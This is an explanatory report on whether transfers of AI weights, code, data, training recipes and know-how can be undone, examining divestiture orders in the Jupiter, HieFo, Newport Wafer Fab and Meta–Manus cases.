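# Can transfers of AI capability be reversed once weights, code and know-how have moved?

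## What moves when an AI capability changes hands, and what would count as reversing it?

An AI capability is something an AI system lets its holder do, such as writing software, finding security flaws or answering questions in chemistry. Capabilities often move between organisations, such as when one company buys another, engineers change jobs, or a laboratory puts a model online for anyone to download. Sometimes a government objects only after the move. Most large economies have some form of foreign-investment review, which lets the government examine, set conditions on, block or undo foreign purchases on national security grounds. The government may order a divestiture, which forces the buyer to sell or return a business it already owns. By then the buyer may have had the seller's code, models and staff for months.

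What such an order can take back depends on what moved. "AI technology" covers at least five things, and people copy, keep and lose each of them in a different way.

### What there is to move

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Current AI systems run on neural networks, programs that pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the weights set how strongly each unit in one layer acts on the units in the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and the developer then saves them to disk. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing. They are stored as ordinary files. DeepSeek,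 a Chinese AI company, gives away the weights of its V4-Pro model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as a series of files of about 14 gigabytes each. These can be copied like any other files, and the giver keeps its own set.

Source code is the set of instructions, written in a programming language, that a computer carries out. An AI company has code for training models, code for running them, and code for turning them into products, for instance by connecting a model to a web browser. Code takes up much less space than weights, and it spreads through ordinary work, since engineers usually keep a full copy of a project (often with its whole history) on their own machines. Here too, the giver keeps everything it hands over. Code and weights can also be transferred separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues,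 2026), Meta's Llama models come with the code to run them but not the code that trained them.

Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. DeepSeek (2026) reports in its technical paper on the V4 models that it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token averages about four bytes of text, the data takes up about 130 terabytes, far more than the weights. The giver still has the data after someone copies it. The recipient of a finished model doesn't need the data to run that model, but would need it to train another.

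The training recipe is the methods, data choices and settings that developers use to make a model, as far as they can write them down. DeepSeek's paper, for example, describes the layout of the network, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the quantity of data and the order of the stages. After the main training run, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It then merged the specialists into one model by distillation.

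Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which moves ability without moving weights. DeepSeek distilled its own models, to which it had full access. A cruder version needs only the text that a model returns to a paying customer.

Some parts of a recipe are so small that one engineer could explain them over the phone and another could remember them. For example, DeepSeek found that one promising way of connecting the layers of a network often made training numerically unstable when the network had many layers. It fixed this by constraining one matrix in each layer to have no negative entries and to have every row and column add up to one. Such a matrix can't amplify the signal that passes through it. The software enforces the constraint by rescaling the columns and then the rows, and repeating this twenty times.

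Recipes in general have this problem, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect such techniques. Their term "algorithmic insights" covers both the recipe and the know-how around it. They see no strong correlation between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to defend, and they say some of the most important ones could be explained in a casual conversation. They also note that the same recipe tends to exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads at once. Anyone who wants to erase it has to find all of these.

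Tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that people have from practice and cannot fully write down. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a practitioners' guide to model training, explains that published papers show what worked but leave out the late-night debugging, the sudden jumps in error and the subtle bugs. Lewis Tunstall, who leads a training team at the same company, goes further in a lecture summary, claiming that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Both accounts come from one group of practitioners, and nobody has measured how much the missing knowledge is worth. But research on how technology spreads between firms starts from a similar view. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) treats AI expertise as often tacit, carried by individual workers and acquired mostly through experience in capable firms.

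People pass on tacit knowledge slowly, by working next to each other. It is less clear than with files whether the giver still has the knowledge afterwards. When an engineer moves to the buyer, the seller loses her and may be worse off for it. But she can also teach her skill to others, so if she trains five new colleagues and then goes back, the buyer still has five people who can do some of what she does.

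### Why "transfer" is a misleading word

Transferring an AI asset usually means copying it, so the original owner still has it. Sending a copied file back therefore restores nothing to the owner, and the recipient loses only the copies that someone finds and deletes. By contrast, if a court reverses the sale of a machine, the seller gets the machine back and the buyer no longer has it.

It helps to see how little time the copying takes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which for present purposes are its weights. On the model's information page, DeepSeek lists the base version as stored mostly at eight bits, or one byte, per parameter. So:

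- 1.6 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.6 terabytes
- 1.6 terabytes × 8 = 12.8 trillion bits
- 12.8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes

This assumes a 10-gigabit line running at its full rated speed, which real lines rarely reach. On a 1-gigabit line, the same copy takes about three and a half hours. The chat version of the model is smaller because it stores most of its parameters in four bits. The training data, on the rough estimate above, would take more than a day to copy even on the faster line. Anyone can download V4-Pro for free, but a secret model of the same size would take just as long to copy. A buyer with one afternoon of unrestricted access would have time to copy the weights several times.

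### How capabilities travel

The routes by which a capability reaches a new holder differ a good deal in how much they carry:

- In an acquisition, the buyer gets the company and with it the files, the contracts and usually the staff.
- Under a licence, the owner keeps title and lets someone else use the weights or the code on agreed terms.
- Hiring brings in skill from the previous employer, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) points to direct evidence of such "learning by hiring" among engineers.
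- A thief, who may be an outside hacker or an employee, copies files or documents without permission.
- An accidental leak happens when someone misconfigures a server, say, or talks too freely at a conference.
- In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot call them back.
- Through distillation, an outsider questions a stronger model many times and trains another model on the answers.

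An acquisition can transfer all five kinds of asset at once. An open release normally transfers only the weights, because most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Distillation transfers none of the original files.

There is little evidence on theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which may reflect good security or poor detection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty specialists which attackers could practicably use which routes to obtain recipes and know-how. The specialists judged that even the least capable class, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, could obtain them through former employees. These expert judgments don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a government that watches only large deals will miss some transfers.

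### What the recipient still needs

A recipient who holds an asset may still be unable to use it, usually because they lack computing power. Weights require the least computing power to use. FriendliAI's page *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which covers the August 2026 version of the model, includes a command for running it on a single machine with four Nvidia GB300 chips. The chips are expensive, but a mid-sized company could buy or rent them.

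By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of data, against about two for running it. V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. The finished model could read or write about 100 trillion tokens with the same amount of computation. Someone who receives only the recipe has to repeat this training, while someone who receives the weights does not. Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

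Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a training technique can in some respects be worth more than a model's weights. Weights give immediate use of one model, while a good technique improves every model its holder trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a language model more helpful. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but would have had a lasting advantage in training new ones.

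Someone who has the recipe also avoids the research and trial runs needed to find it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its earlier V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, a figure that excludes all the previous research and trial runs. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The final run is thus a small part of a developer's spending, although the gap between the two figures is not the cost of that earlier work, because the hardware also served other purposes.

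All this applies only to a recipient that can use what it has. A recipe is of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, although, according to the same paper, its holder could still sell it to someone who has them. Chips are the exception here because, like the factory machine, each one sits in one place and a supplier or a government can withhold it.

### Four senses of reversal

When officials announce that a deal has been unwound, they could mean any of four things.

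The most familiar kind of reversal is a return of ownership, in which legal title and control go back. The buyer hands back the shares, the founders run their company again, and the patents return to the previous owner's name.

Destroying the copies leaves the recipient without the files. Its engineers wipe the weights from servers, laptops and backup tapes, and ideally an outsider verifies that they have done so.

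Loss of ability is a more demanding test, since the recipient must no longer be able to do what the transfer let it do. Suppose a bank acquired a model that catches twice as much fraud as its old system. The transfer has been reversed by this test if the bank can catch only as much fraud as it did before, whatever it tries.

Restoring the seller's lead is a weaker standard for reversal, because the buyer keeps the ability but falls as far behind as it was before. If the seller was a year ahead and the buyer caught up by acquiring its model, the lead is restored once the seller has something a year better and the buyer is still running the old model. Developers do measure gaps in time. DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by about three to six months.

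One of these reversals can happen without the others. A recipient that distils a model and then deletes the original weights still keeps much of the ability. A recipient that keeps every file but loses access to chips loses the ability, at least until it finds other chips. The original holder can regain its lead even if the recipient keeps both the files and the ability.

For government orders, the most important case is one in which ownership is returned but the buyer keeps the ability it gained. Suppose a buyer has held a company for six months when the order arrives. Its engineers have read the training code, met with the seller's staff and heard which approaches failed. The buyer complies in full by giving back the shares, wiping the files and sending the seller's staff home. Its own engineers still remember what they learned, and with enough chips and data they can train a model that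 does the same job without breaching the order. How much they manage will depend on what they had time to learn, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible. Meta bought Manus, an AI firm in Singapore, for $2 billion and had to give it up after China blocked the deal. The visible steps in that case were ones that affect ownership, files and access. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta had shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems. Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026) reported that the return to independence would wipe some data going back to late December.

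"Can it be reversed?" is therefore a different question for each asset and each sense of the word.

| Asset | Return of ownership | Destruction of copies | Loss of ability | Restored lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Does title go back? | Can anyone show that no copy remains? | Can the recipient still run them, or a model distilled from them? | How soon does a better model overtake them? |
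| Source code | Who owns the recipient's changes to it? | Do copies survive on engineers' machines? | Can people who have read it write it again? | How fast does it go out of date? |
| Training data | Do the rights to it go back? | Does deletion matter once a model has learned from it? | Can the recipient gather similar data? | Does the giver have a continuing supply of new data? |
| Training recipe | Does the law still treat it as the giver's secret? | Who finds all the notes and documents? | Can the recipient train a comparable model from memory? | How soon do others discover or surpass it? |
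| Tacit knowledge | Can a company own a skill? | Is there anything to delete? | Do people lose it without practice? | Does it help the recipient keep pace unaided? |

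## What can a government order once a deal has closed?

In the United States, the power to undo a finished purchase comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress enacted in 1988. It lets the President suspend or prohibit a foreign acquisition, however long ago the deal closed, if he finds credible evidence that the buyer might take action that threatens national security, and if he finds that no other law (apart from a statute on emergency economic powers) protects the country well enough. Courts can't review either finding. CFIUS, a committee of government departments chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, screens the acquisitions.

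### How a review reaches a finished deal

Notifying CFIUS is voluntary for most deals. A buyer that files a notice gets an answer on a fixed schedule, which CFIUS sets out in its annual report for 2025. The committee has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation. If it concludes that no mitigation agreement would address the risk, and the parties won't abandon the deal, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. A deal that CFIUS clears gets a "safe harbor", which means the government won't normally reopen it unless the parties misled the committee or broke a mitigation agreement.

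A buyer that doesn't notify the committee has no such protection. Its deal stays open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Under the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, a review the parties haven't asked for can still begin more than three years after closing, but only the committee's chairperson can file the agency notice that starts it.

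CFIUS staff also look for unreported deals, using public tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, looked more closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. CFIUS gives no breakdown of the rest, so we can't tell from these figures how many risky deals get through.

The US government can order a buyer to sell a company years after the deal closed, as it did with Jupiter Systems. Jupiter makes hardware and software that arrange many video feeds on a wall of screens, and some of its products are used in US military and critical infrastructure systems. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought it in 2020 without telling CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing in 2024, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. Suirui still hadn't sold by February 2026, when the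 Department of Justice sued. The department had never before gone to court to enforce such an order. On 26 May 2026, almost six years after Suirui bought Jupiter, the court put the company under a receiver, an outsider who runs it under the court's direction.

In that lawsuit, Suirui argued that the government couldn't show irreparable harm, because the deal had closed years earlier and nobody had pointed to anything harmful Suirui had done since. The court disagreed, finding that Suirui's continued control was itself an imminent risk. As the Congressional Research Service describes the case, the danger lay in what an owner might do next, and taking away the owner's control addresses that kind of danger quite well. It doesn't undo anything Suirui's engineers may have learned from Jupiter in the meantime, although the order did require Suirui and its personnel to immediately stop accessing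 certain non-public information.

Section 721 covers takeovers, some property deals and some minority investments in sensitive businesses. A foreign company that hires a US laboratory's engineers, or downloads weights that a developer has published, hasn't made such a deal, so the President can't use Section 721 to block or undo the transfer. Other laws may apply.

### The order against HieFo

A presidential order of 2 January 2026 shows in detail what the US government demands when it unwinds a technology purchase. The purchased business made chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor used in the lasers that send data through optical fibre, including within and between data centres. It belonged to EMCORE, a New Jersey company that had decided to leave the chip business and had let the factory in Alhambra, California, go idle. On 30 April 2024 EMCORE sold the equipment, contracts, inventory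 and intellectual property to a new company called HieFo. EMCORE's *Current Report*, a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the price as $2.92 million in cash plus certain liabilities.

HieFo is a Delaware corporation, but under section 721 it matters who controls a company as well as where it is registered. The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses it. A Chinese citizen co-founded and led HieFo, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026). HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the committee's staff had found the deal. It then failed to resolve their concerns about its ownership and control, according to EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*.

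The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* (2026) begins with the two findings that the law requires. It says that HieFo "might take action" against US security, but does not accuse the company of theft or sabotage. Section 2 sets out what HieFo must do.

Clause (a) prohibits the purchase, which had closed twenty months earlier, and bars HieFo and its affiliates (including foreign shareholders) from owning any interest in the assets. US nationals who sat on HieFo's board in November 2025 don't count as affiliates for this purpose. Clause (b) gives HieFo 180 days, until 1 July 2026, to dispose of everything it bought, "wherever located", including the intellectual property. CFIUS can extend the deadline.

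None of these clauses returns the business to EMCORE, which had itself changed hands in February 2025 and has said that it isn't a party to the matter. "Return of ownership" therefore slightly overstates what a US divestiture order does, because the buyer has to give up title but can transfer it to anyone the government accepts.

Until the sale is complete and CFIUS has verified it, HieFo has to operate under a set of controls:

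- It can't give anyone outside the company access to the factory, the computer systems, the products or non-public technical information unless CFIUS approves.
- It can't dissolve, reorganise or move assets in a way that would obstruct the sale.
- It must certify every week that it is complying, and describe its progress towards a sale.
- It must let officials into its US premises to copy records, inspect computer systems and interview staff, and CFIUS can require audits without paying for them.

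The first of these only keeps outsiders from getting in, and HieFo's own people keep their access. The order in the Jupiter case shut out the buyer's personnel, which was possible because Suirui and Jupiter were separate companies with separate staff. At HieFo, the buyer's staff were the people running the factory, so shutting them out would have meant closing the business that the government wanted to keep going in American hands.

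Clause (g) gives CFIUS a check on who buys the factory, without which HieFo could have sold it to an associate. HieFo must name its intended buyer, and CFIUS then has 30 days to object. The committee may ask whether the buyer is American, and whether it has contractual, financial, family or employment ties to HieFo, its officers or its employees.

Clause (f)(ii) comes closest to addressing the problem of copying. After the sale, HieFo must certify in writing that it and its affiliates have "destroyed or transferred all intellectual property" belonging to the business, "including copies thereof". CFIUS can order an audit to check this, and it has 90 days from the certification to finish verifying the sale as a whole.

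The clause covers only what is in their "possession or control". If HieFo had passed a file to someone unconnected with it in 2024 or 2025, that file would be outside its control by January 2026, and HieFo could truthfully sign the certificate even though the copy still existed. There is no public evidence that HieFo passed on any such file. The ban on outside access wouldn't cover an earlier transfer because it runs only from the date of the order. Nobody can destroy or hand over what an engineer remembers, either. The order doesn't define "intellectual property", which in law can include trade secrets, so a lawyer might argue that the clause covers some of the know-how. Even then, the company could transfer the legal right to a secret while its engineers still knew it.

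For model weights, a clause like this would be about as good as a written demand can be. Auditors can search for files, and a signed certificate gives the company something to lose if it lies. But the buyer had twenty months before the order, far longer than it takes to copy even a very large model. The order also allows on-site inspections only in the United States, so a copy held abroad would have to be found through the certificate, an audit or an interview.

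### What happened to HieFo

On 3 March 2026, sixty days after the order and well before the deadline, the American chip company Semtech (2026) announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash. CFIUS had reviewed the sale and didn't object. A forced sale doesn't have to lose the original buyer money. Semtech's cash price was more than eleven times what HieFo had paid EMCORE, although HieFo had also taken on liabilities and spent an undisclosed amount restarting the factory.

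Semtech bought the company, not just the assets that the order listed. HieFo's servers and the designs on them now belong to an American owner, so HieFo has no reason to wipe them. The destruction clause now matters only for any copies that HieFo's former shareholders or other affiliates kept. Neither HieFo nor CFIUS seems to have published the certificate, the result of any audit or a confirmation that the divestment is complete. This is normal, because the law requires CFIUS to keep confidential whatever the parties tell it, but it means that outsiders can confirm only the change of owner.

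### Did the order deal with the risk?

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* identifies two risks, one of which is that HieFo might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. The sale to Semtech almost completely removes this risk, because the factory is in California, its owner is American, and Semtech says it plans to expand production there.

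The order does much less about the other risk, "potential access" to EMCORE's intellectual property, proprietary know-how and expertise. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), HieFo's founder and chief executive, Genzao Zhang, had been EMCORE's vice president of engineering. He didn't need the purchase to learn how EMCORE made its chips. HieFo also hired EMCORE's original key scientists, engineers and operations team, and said it had inherited more than four decades of expertise that way, according to PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production*.

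That team's next steps suggest that much of the business was in its people. They spent about three months bringing the idle equipment back up, growing the crystal layers for the chips and restarting each stage of production. The factory resumed work on 23 August 2024, and HieFo said its devices had passed reliability tests and one new design was ready for volume production. These are the company's own claims, and it had the original machines. Still, a buyer with the same machines and none of the staff would probably have needed longer.

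The order does not limit where any of these people may work or how they may use what they know. The private contract for the original sale went further. EMCORE promised not to compete with the chip business for five years and not to rehire any employee who had moved to HieFo. That hiring ban is the only published restriction on people in the case, and its purpose was to stop the know-how from returning to the seller.

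The order makes reasonable sense if officials were mainly worried that HieFo would pass EMCORE's methods on to others in future. HieFo's engineers had their knowledge before the deal, and no government could have taken it from them. The purchase added an owner who could direct the team, pay for further development and decide which outsiders got access. The order ended that arrangement, and from January 2026 it also restricted outside access. The Treasury hasn't said whose access it feared, so it is hard to tell whether this was the main worry.

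The sale may also have kept much of the know-how in the United States. Semtech emphasized the people it was bringing in and announced that it would hire more. If most of the engineers stay, their skill remains with Semtech rather than going to a foreign competitor. But Semtech has to persuade them to stay with salaries and interesting work, and in the same announcement it lists keeping employees among the risks of the deal. What Zhang and the other founders have done since the sale isn't public.

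CFIUS could have gone further without making it public. Clause (l) lets it impose extra conditions until it has verified the divestment, and those could in principle have included limits on particular staff. The President also kept the right to issue further orders about the deal. Nothing in the public record suggests that either used these powers.

### Newport Wafer Fab, where know-how was the stated risk

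The United Kingdom has a similar power under its National Security and Investment Act 2021. Ministers can generally call in a deal for up to five years after it closes, and the Act applies to deals from as early as November 2020, before Parliament had passed it. Its best-known use concerned Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, Wingtech, raised its stake in the factory from 14 to 100 per cent in July 2021. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory.

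The government gave two reasons in its published notice, both about knowledge. First, the site might resume work on compound semiconductors (a family that includes indium phosphide), and the technology and know-how from that work could undermine British capabilities. Second, the factory's location among other specialist firms and research groups in South Wales could give Nexperia access to their expertise.

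Both of these risks were still in the future: the government was worried about work the factory might do and contacts its owner might make, and a sale can prevent those by removing the owner. This makes Newport an easier case than HieFo, whose engineers already had the expertise that the Treasury wanted to protect. The published version of the British notice required a sale but didn't mention destroying files or what Nexperia's staff had already seen. Vishay, an American electronics company, agreed to buy the factory for $177 million and completed the purchase in March 2024. By then Nexperia had owned all of it for 32 months. Whether Nexperia took any useful knowledge with it isn't public either.

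### China's broader wording

China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment took effect in January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, runs the reviews with the Ministry of Commerce. Investors must report deals that would give them actual control in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology and other key technologies. If a buyer fails to report such a deal, the reviewing office can order it to do so. A decision after review is final.

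If the office prohibits a deal that has already gone through, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline. They must also take whatever other measures are necessary to restore the situation from before the investment and to eliminate its effect on national security. (China's outbound-investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, deal with the opposite flow, Chinese investment abroad.)

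The duty to restore the earlier situation is much wider than anything in the order against HieFo. An American official has to point to a clause, such as the one on copies, and the company can answer that it has complied. A Chinese official could argue that the earlier situation hasn't returned as long as the buyer's engineers can still build what they learned to build. This gives Chinese officials a great deal of bargaining power, but the measures don't explain how a company would make its engineers lose that ability, or how anyone would check.

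### Which kinds of reversal the law reaches

All three systems can take ownership away from the buyer, which is what the powers were designed to do. The HieFo and Newport cases show that this works, though it took sixty days for HieFo and sixteen months for Newport. The Jupiter case shows that a buyer can resist for some time, and that a court can then remove it from control.

Governments are less consistent about requiring that copies be destroyed. The order against HieFo expressly requires it, calls for a certificate and allows for an audit. The published British notice doesn't mention it, and in China it would have to fall under the "other measures" that officials consider necessary.

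Neither the American order nor the British notice requires the buyer to lose the ability it has acquired. Only the Chinese wording is broad enough to cover that, and China's order to Meta over Manus may show what a buyer has to give up in practice.

None of the three orders is designed to restore the seller's lead, and none requires an assessment of how far ahead the seller was before the deal or how far the buyer has caught up. A forced sale may help indirectly, because a buyer that has lost the business no longer sees its new designs or works alongside its engineers. How much this helps depends on how quickly the technology advances.

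## What did China get back when it ordered Meta to undo the Manus purchase?

Manus makes an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A user can ask it to rank a folder of job applications, for example, and it works through the steps on a computer in the cloud, reading files, browsing the web and writing code. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022. According to *The Meta-Manus deal*, by the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026), China's order that Meta undo the purchase was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in the country's AI sector. The case is a good test of China's broad requirement to restore the earlier situation, because Meta had already paid for Manus and begun to absorb it.

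### From launch to sale

Manus opened to invited users on 6 March 2025. Its demonstration video drew more than a million views in 20 hours, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Manus was being compared with DeepSeek and that its first users had mixed reactions. In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

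Manus's new investor, Benchmark, demanded a complete exit from China, while regulators didn't want Chinese engineers to go abroad, according to Song Sihang (宋思杭, 2026) in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (roughly "Manus is independent, but it has missed the window for agents"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It kept only about 40 of its roughly 120 staff in China and planned to move them. The three co-founders moved too, according to The Star's *Manus AI's 'de-China' playbook is a trap* (2025). So the core of the team was leaving China five months before Meta bought the company.

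Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) cited unnamed sources who put the price at more than $2 billion and said the two sides had agreed in about ten days. Meta planned to keep selling the Manus service and to build Manus's agents into its own products. AP's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025) reported that Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would stop operating in China.

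The deal closed in December and Meta went on to integrate the business, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), although Zhou and some news reports call it a proposed acquisition. In February 2026 Meta added a Manus shortcut to the menu of Ads Manager, its tool for businesses that advertise on its platforms, as PPC Land's *Manus AI lands inside Meta Ads Manager* (2026) reported. Meta also planned to give its internal staff assistant, Metamate, some of Manus's functions, according to a Reuters report relayed by TMTPost's *Manus这次，直接冲着"人"去了*.

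### The review, the exit bans and the order

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the purchase, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). Neither party was formally Chinese. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* identifies the buyer as a Delaware corporation and the company on the selling side as Singaporean.

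In March the authorities summoned two of the founders to Beijing for questioning and stopped them from leaving the country, The Next Web reported. They were Xiao Hong, who ran the business, and Ji Yichao, its chief scientist. The public evidence for these exit bans consists of press reports, which don't make clear whether or when the bans ended.

The bans affected know-how more directly than anything in the American order against HieFo. Song describes Ji as the person who contributed most to the product. While Ji was stuck in China, he couldn't sit beside Meta's engineers in Singapore or California and show them how things worked. But he may still have been able to join video calls, and the ban couldn't take back whatever he had explained in January and February.

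The National Development and Reform Commission's office for reviewing foreign investments issued the order on 27 April. The published version is one sentence long. In the English text of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office prohibits foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. The sentence doesn't mention code, data or staff. The commission gave no reasons and didn't name Meta, as AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted.

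A more detailed demand is known only from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* summarises. Chinese officials reportedly gave the parties several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, and could impose penalties if they failed. This is plausible because it closely follows the wording of the Chinese review measures. But no official text confirms it, so outsiders don't know what counted as "technology" or whether the demand covered what Meta's engineers had built from Manus's work.

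Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law". It still didn't contest the order, according to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How the companies separated

At the start of June, Meta put up a firewall that shut Manus and its staff out of Meta's internal data systems, and told its own employees to stop using Manus tools for internal projects. Most of what is known about the firewall comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Bloomberg reporters Fan and Griffin, in *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Meta had by then owned Manus for about five months. If access did stay open until June, it lasted about five weeks after the order. In the Jupiter case, by contrast, the order cut off some of the buyer's access at once.

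Fan and Griffin also report on an internal memo that Bloomberg saw, which is better evidence than an anonymous recollection. In it, Meta said it was "sunsetting" Manus and told staff to start nothing new on the platform and to move their Manus projects to Meta's systems. These projects were presumably things employees had made with Manus, such as automated reports or prototypes, rather than Manus's source code. Even so, the work and some of the working methods stayed with Meta. The contents of the projects aren't public, so we can't tell whether this was consistent with the reported demand.

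The Next Web questioned how complete the split was, because in June Manus users could still connect their accounts to Instagram and Meta's Ads Manager. This is weak evidence that the separation was incomplete, since Manus offered similar connections to Gmail and GitHub, which Meta doesn't own.

Sorting out the money took longer. Quartz (2026) listed the obstacles in May: Meta had paid, Manus's employees had joined Meta, and the early investors had sold their shares. The founders first considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors towards a buyback. By mid-June the original investors were planning to buy the company back themselves for $2 billion, according to a report by The Information relayed in The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was in talks to take the largest stake, according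 to *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

On 11 August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again. A person close to the company told the Chinese financial magazine Caixin that Tencent and two investment firms, ZhenFund and HSG, were among the shareholders who had bought Manus back for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Song, writing the same day, warned that the announcement didn't mean the parties had settled the shares, the price and the governance of the company. On 1 September Manus said that it had formally resumed independent operations and that its founding team would continue to lead it.

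### Did Manus's model weights go to Meta?

The Manus case probably doesn't test whether a government can get a model back, because Manus didn't build its own model. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) says this directly. According to Song, Ji has publicly acknowledged that Manus relied on open-source tools and on outside models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. The technology writer Siegler described the same arrangement when Meta bought the company, and wondered whether suppliers that competed with Meta would continue it. Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* claims that Manus's value lay in "its model weights and engineering know-how", and that both had been flowing freely into Meta, but it is probably wrong about the weights.

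Anthropic's customers send text to Claude and get text back without receiving the model's weights, so Manus had no Claude weights to pass on. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, and Meta could have downloaded those without buying Manus. Manus may have trained a Qwen model further on its own data, which would have given it weights of its own that Meta could copy. Nothing in the public accounts shows that this happened.

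Manus did own the software around the models, which developers call a harness. A harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it chooses, such as opening a page or running a program, and feeds the results back so it can choose the next one. Manus also had a record of what its users asked an agent to do. Such records could help another developer see where agents fail, though there are no reports that Meta used them for this. And it had a business, with subscriptions worth more than $100 million a year by December 2025.

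Song doubts that the software was hard to copy, and thinks the company's real strengths were its product judgement, its skill in fitting the parts together, and its success in finding paying users before its rivals did. If that's right, the code was among the less valuable things Meta received, and Meta would lose little by deleting it.

### What came back

Ownership did come back, though probably not to quite the same people as before. Manus's own statements confirm that it is independent and that the founders lead it. The share purchase rests on Caixin's source and on earlier reports of the negotiations. None of these names Benchmark among the buyers, so Manus may now be more Chinese-owned than it was before Meta came along. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part, according to AsiaOne's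 *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). (The larger figure in the title is in Singapore dollars.)

The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). If this figure and Caixin's are both right, the investors who bought Manus back paid about as much as Meta had, and within two months held shares in a company worth about twice that.

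It's less clear that the team came back to China. Most of Manus's employees were in Singapore when Meta bought it. In June the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, but its announcement of independence doesn't settle whether it did. It's also unclear whether everyone below the founders left Meta, because neither company seems to have published headcounts from before and after the split. Even a few engineers who stayed could keep explaining Manus's designs to their colleagues.

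There is hardly any evidence about the destruction of copies. The only deletion with a public date, scheduled for 23 and 24 August, was of customers' files and task histories on Manus, so it isn't such evidence. Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase. Customers could back up their data first and restore it to Manus from 25 August, and Manus later said there was no deadline for doing so. Stanciuc notes that Manus hasn't disclosed how much data or how many users were involved.

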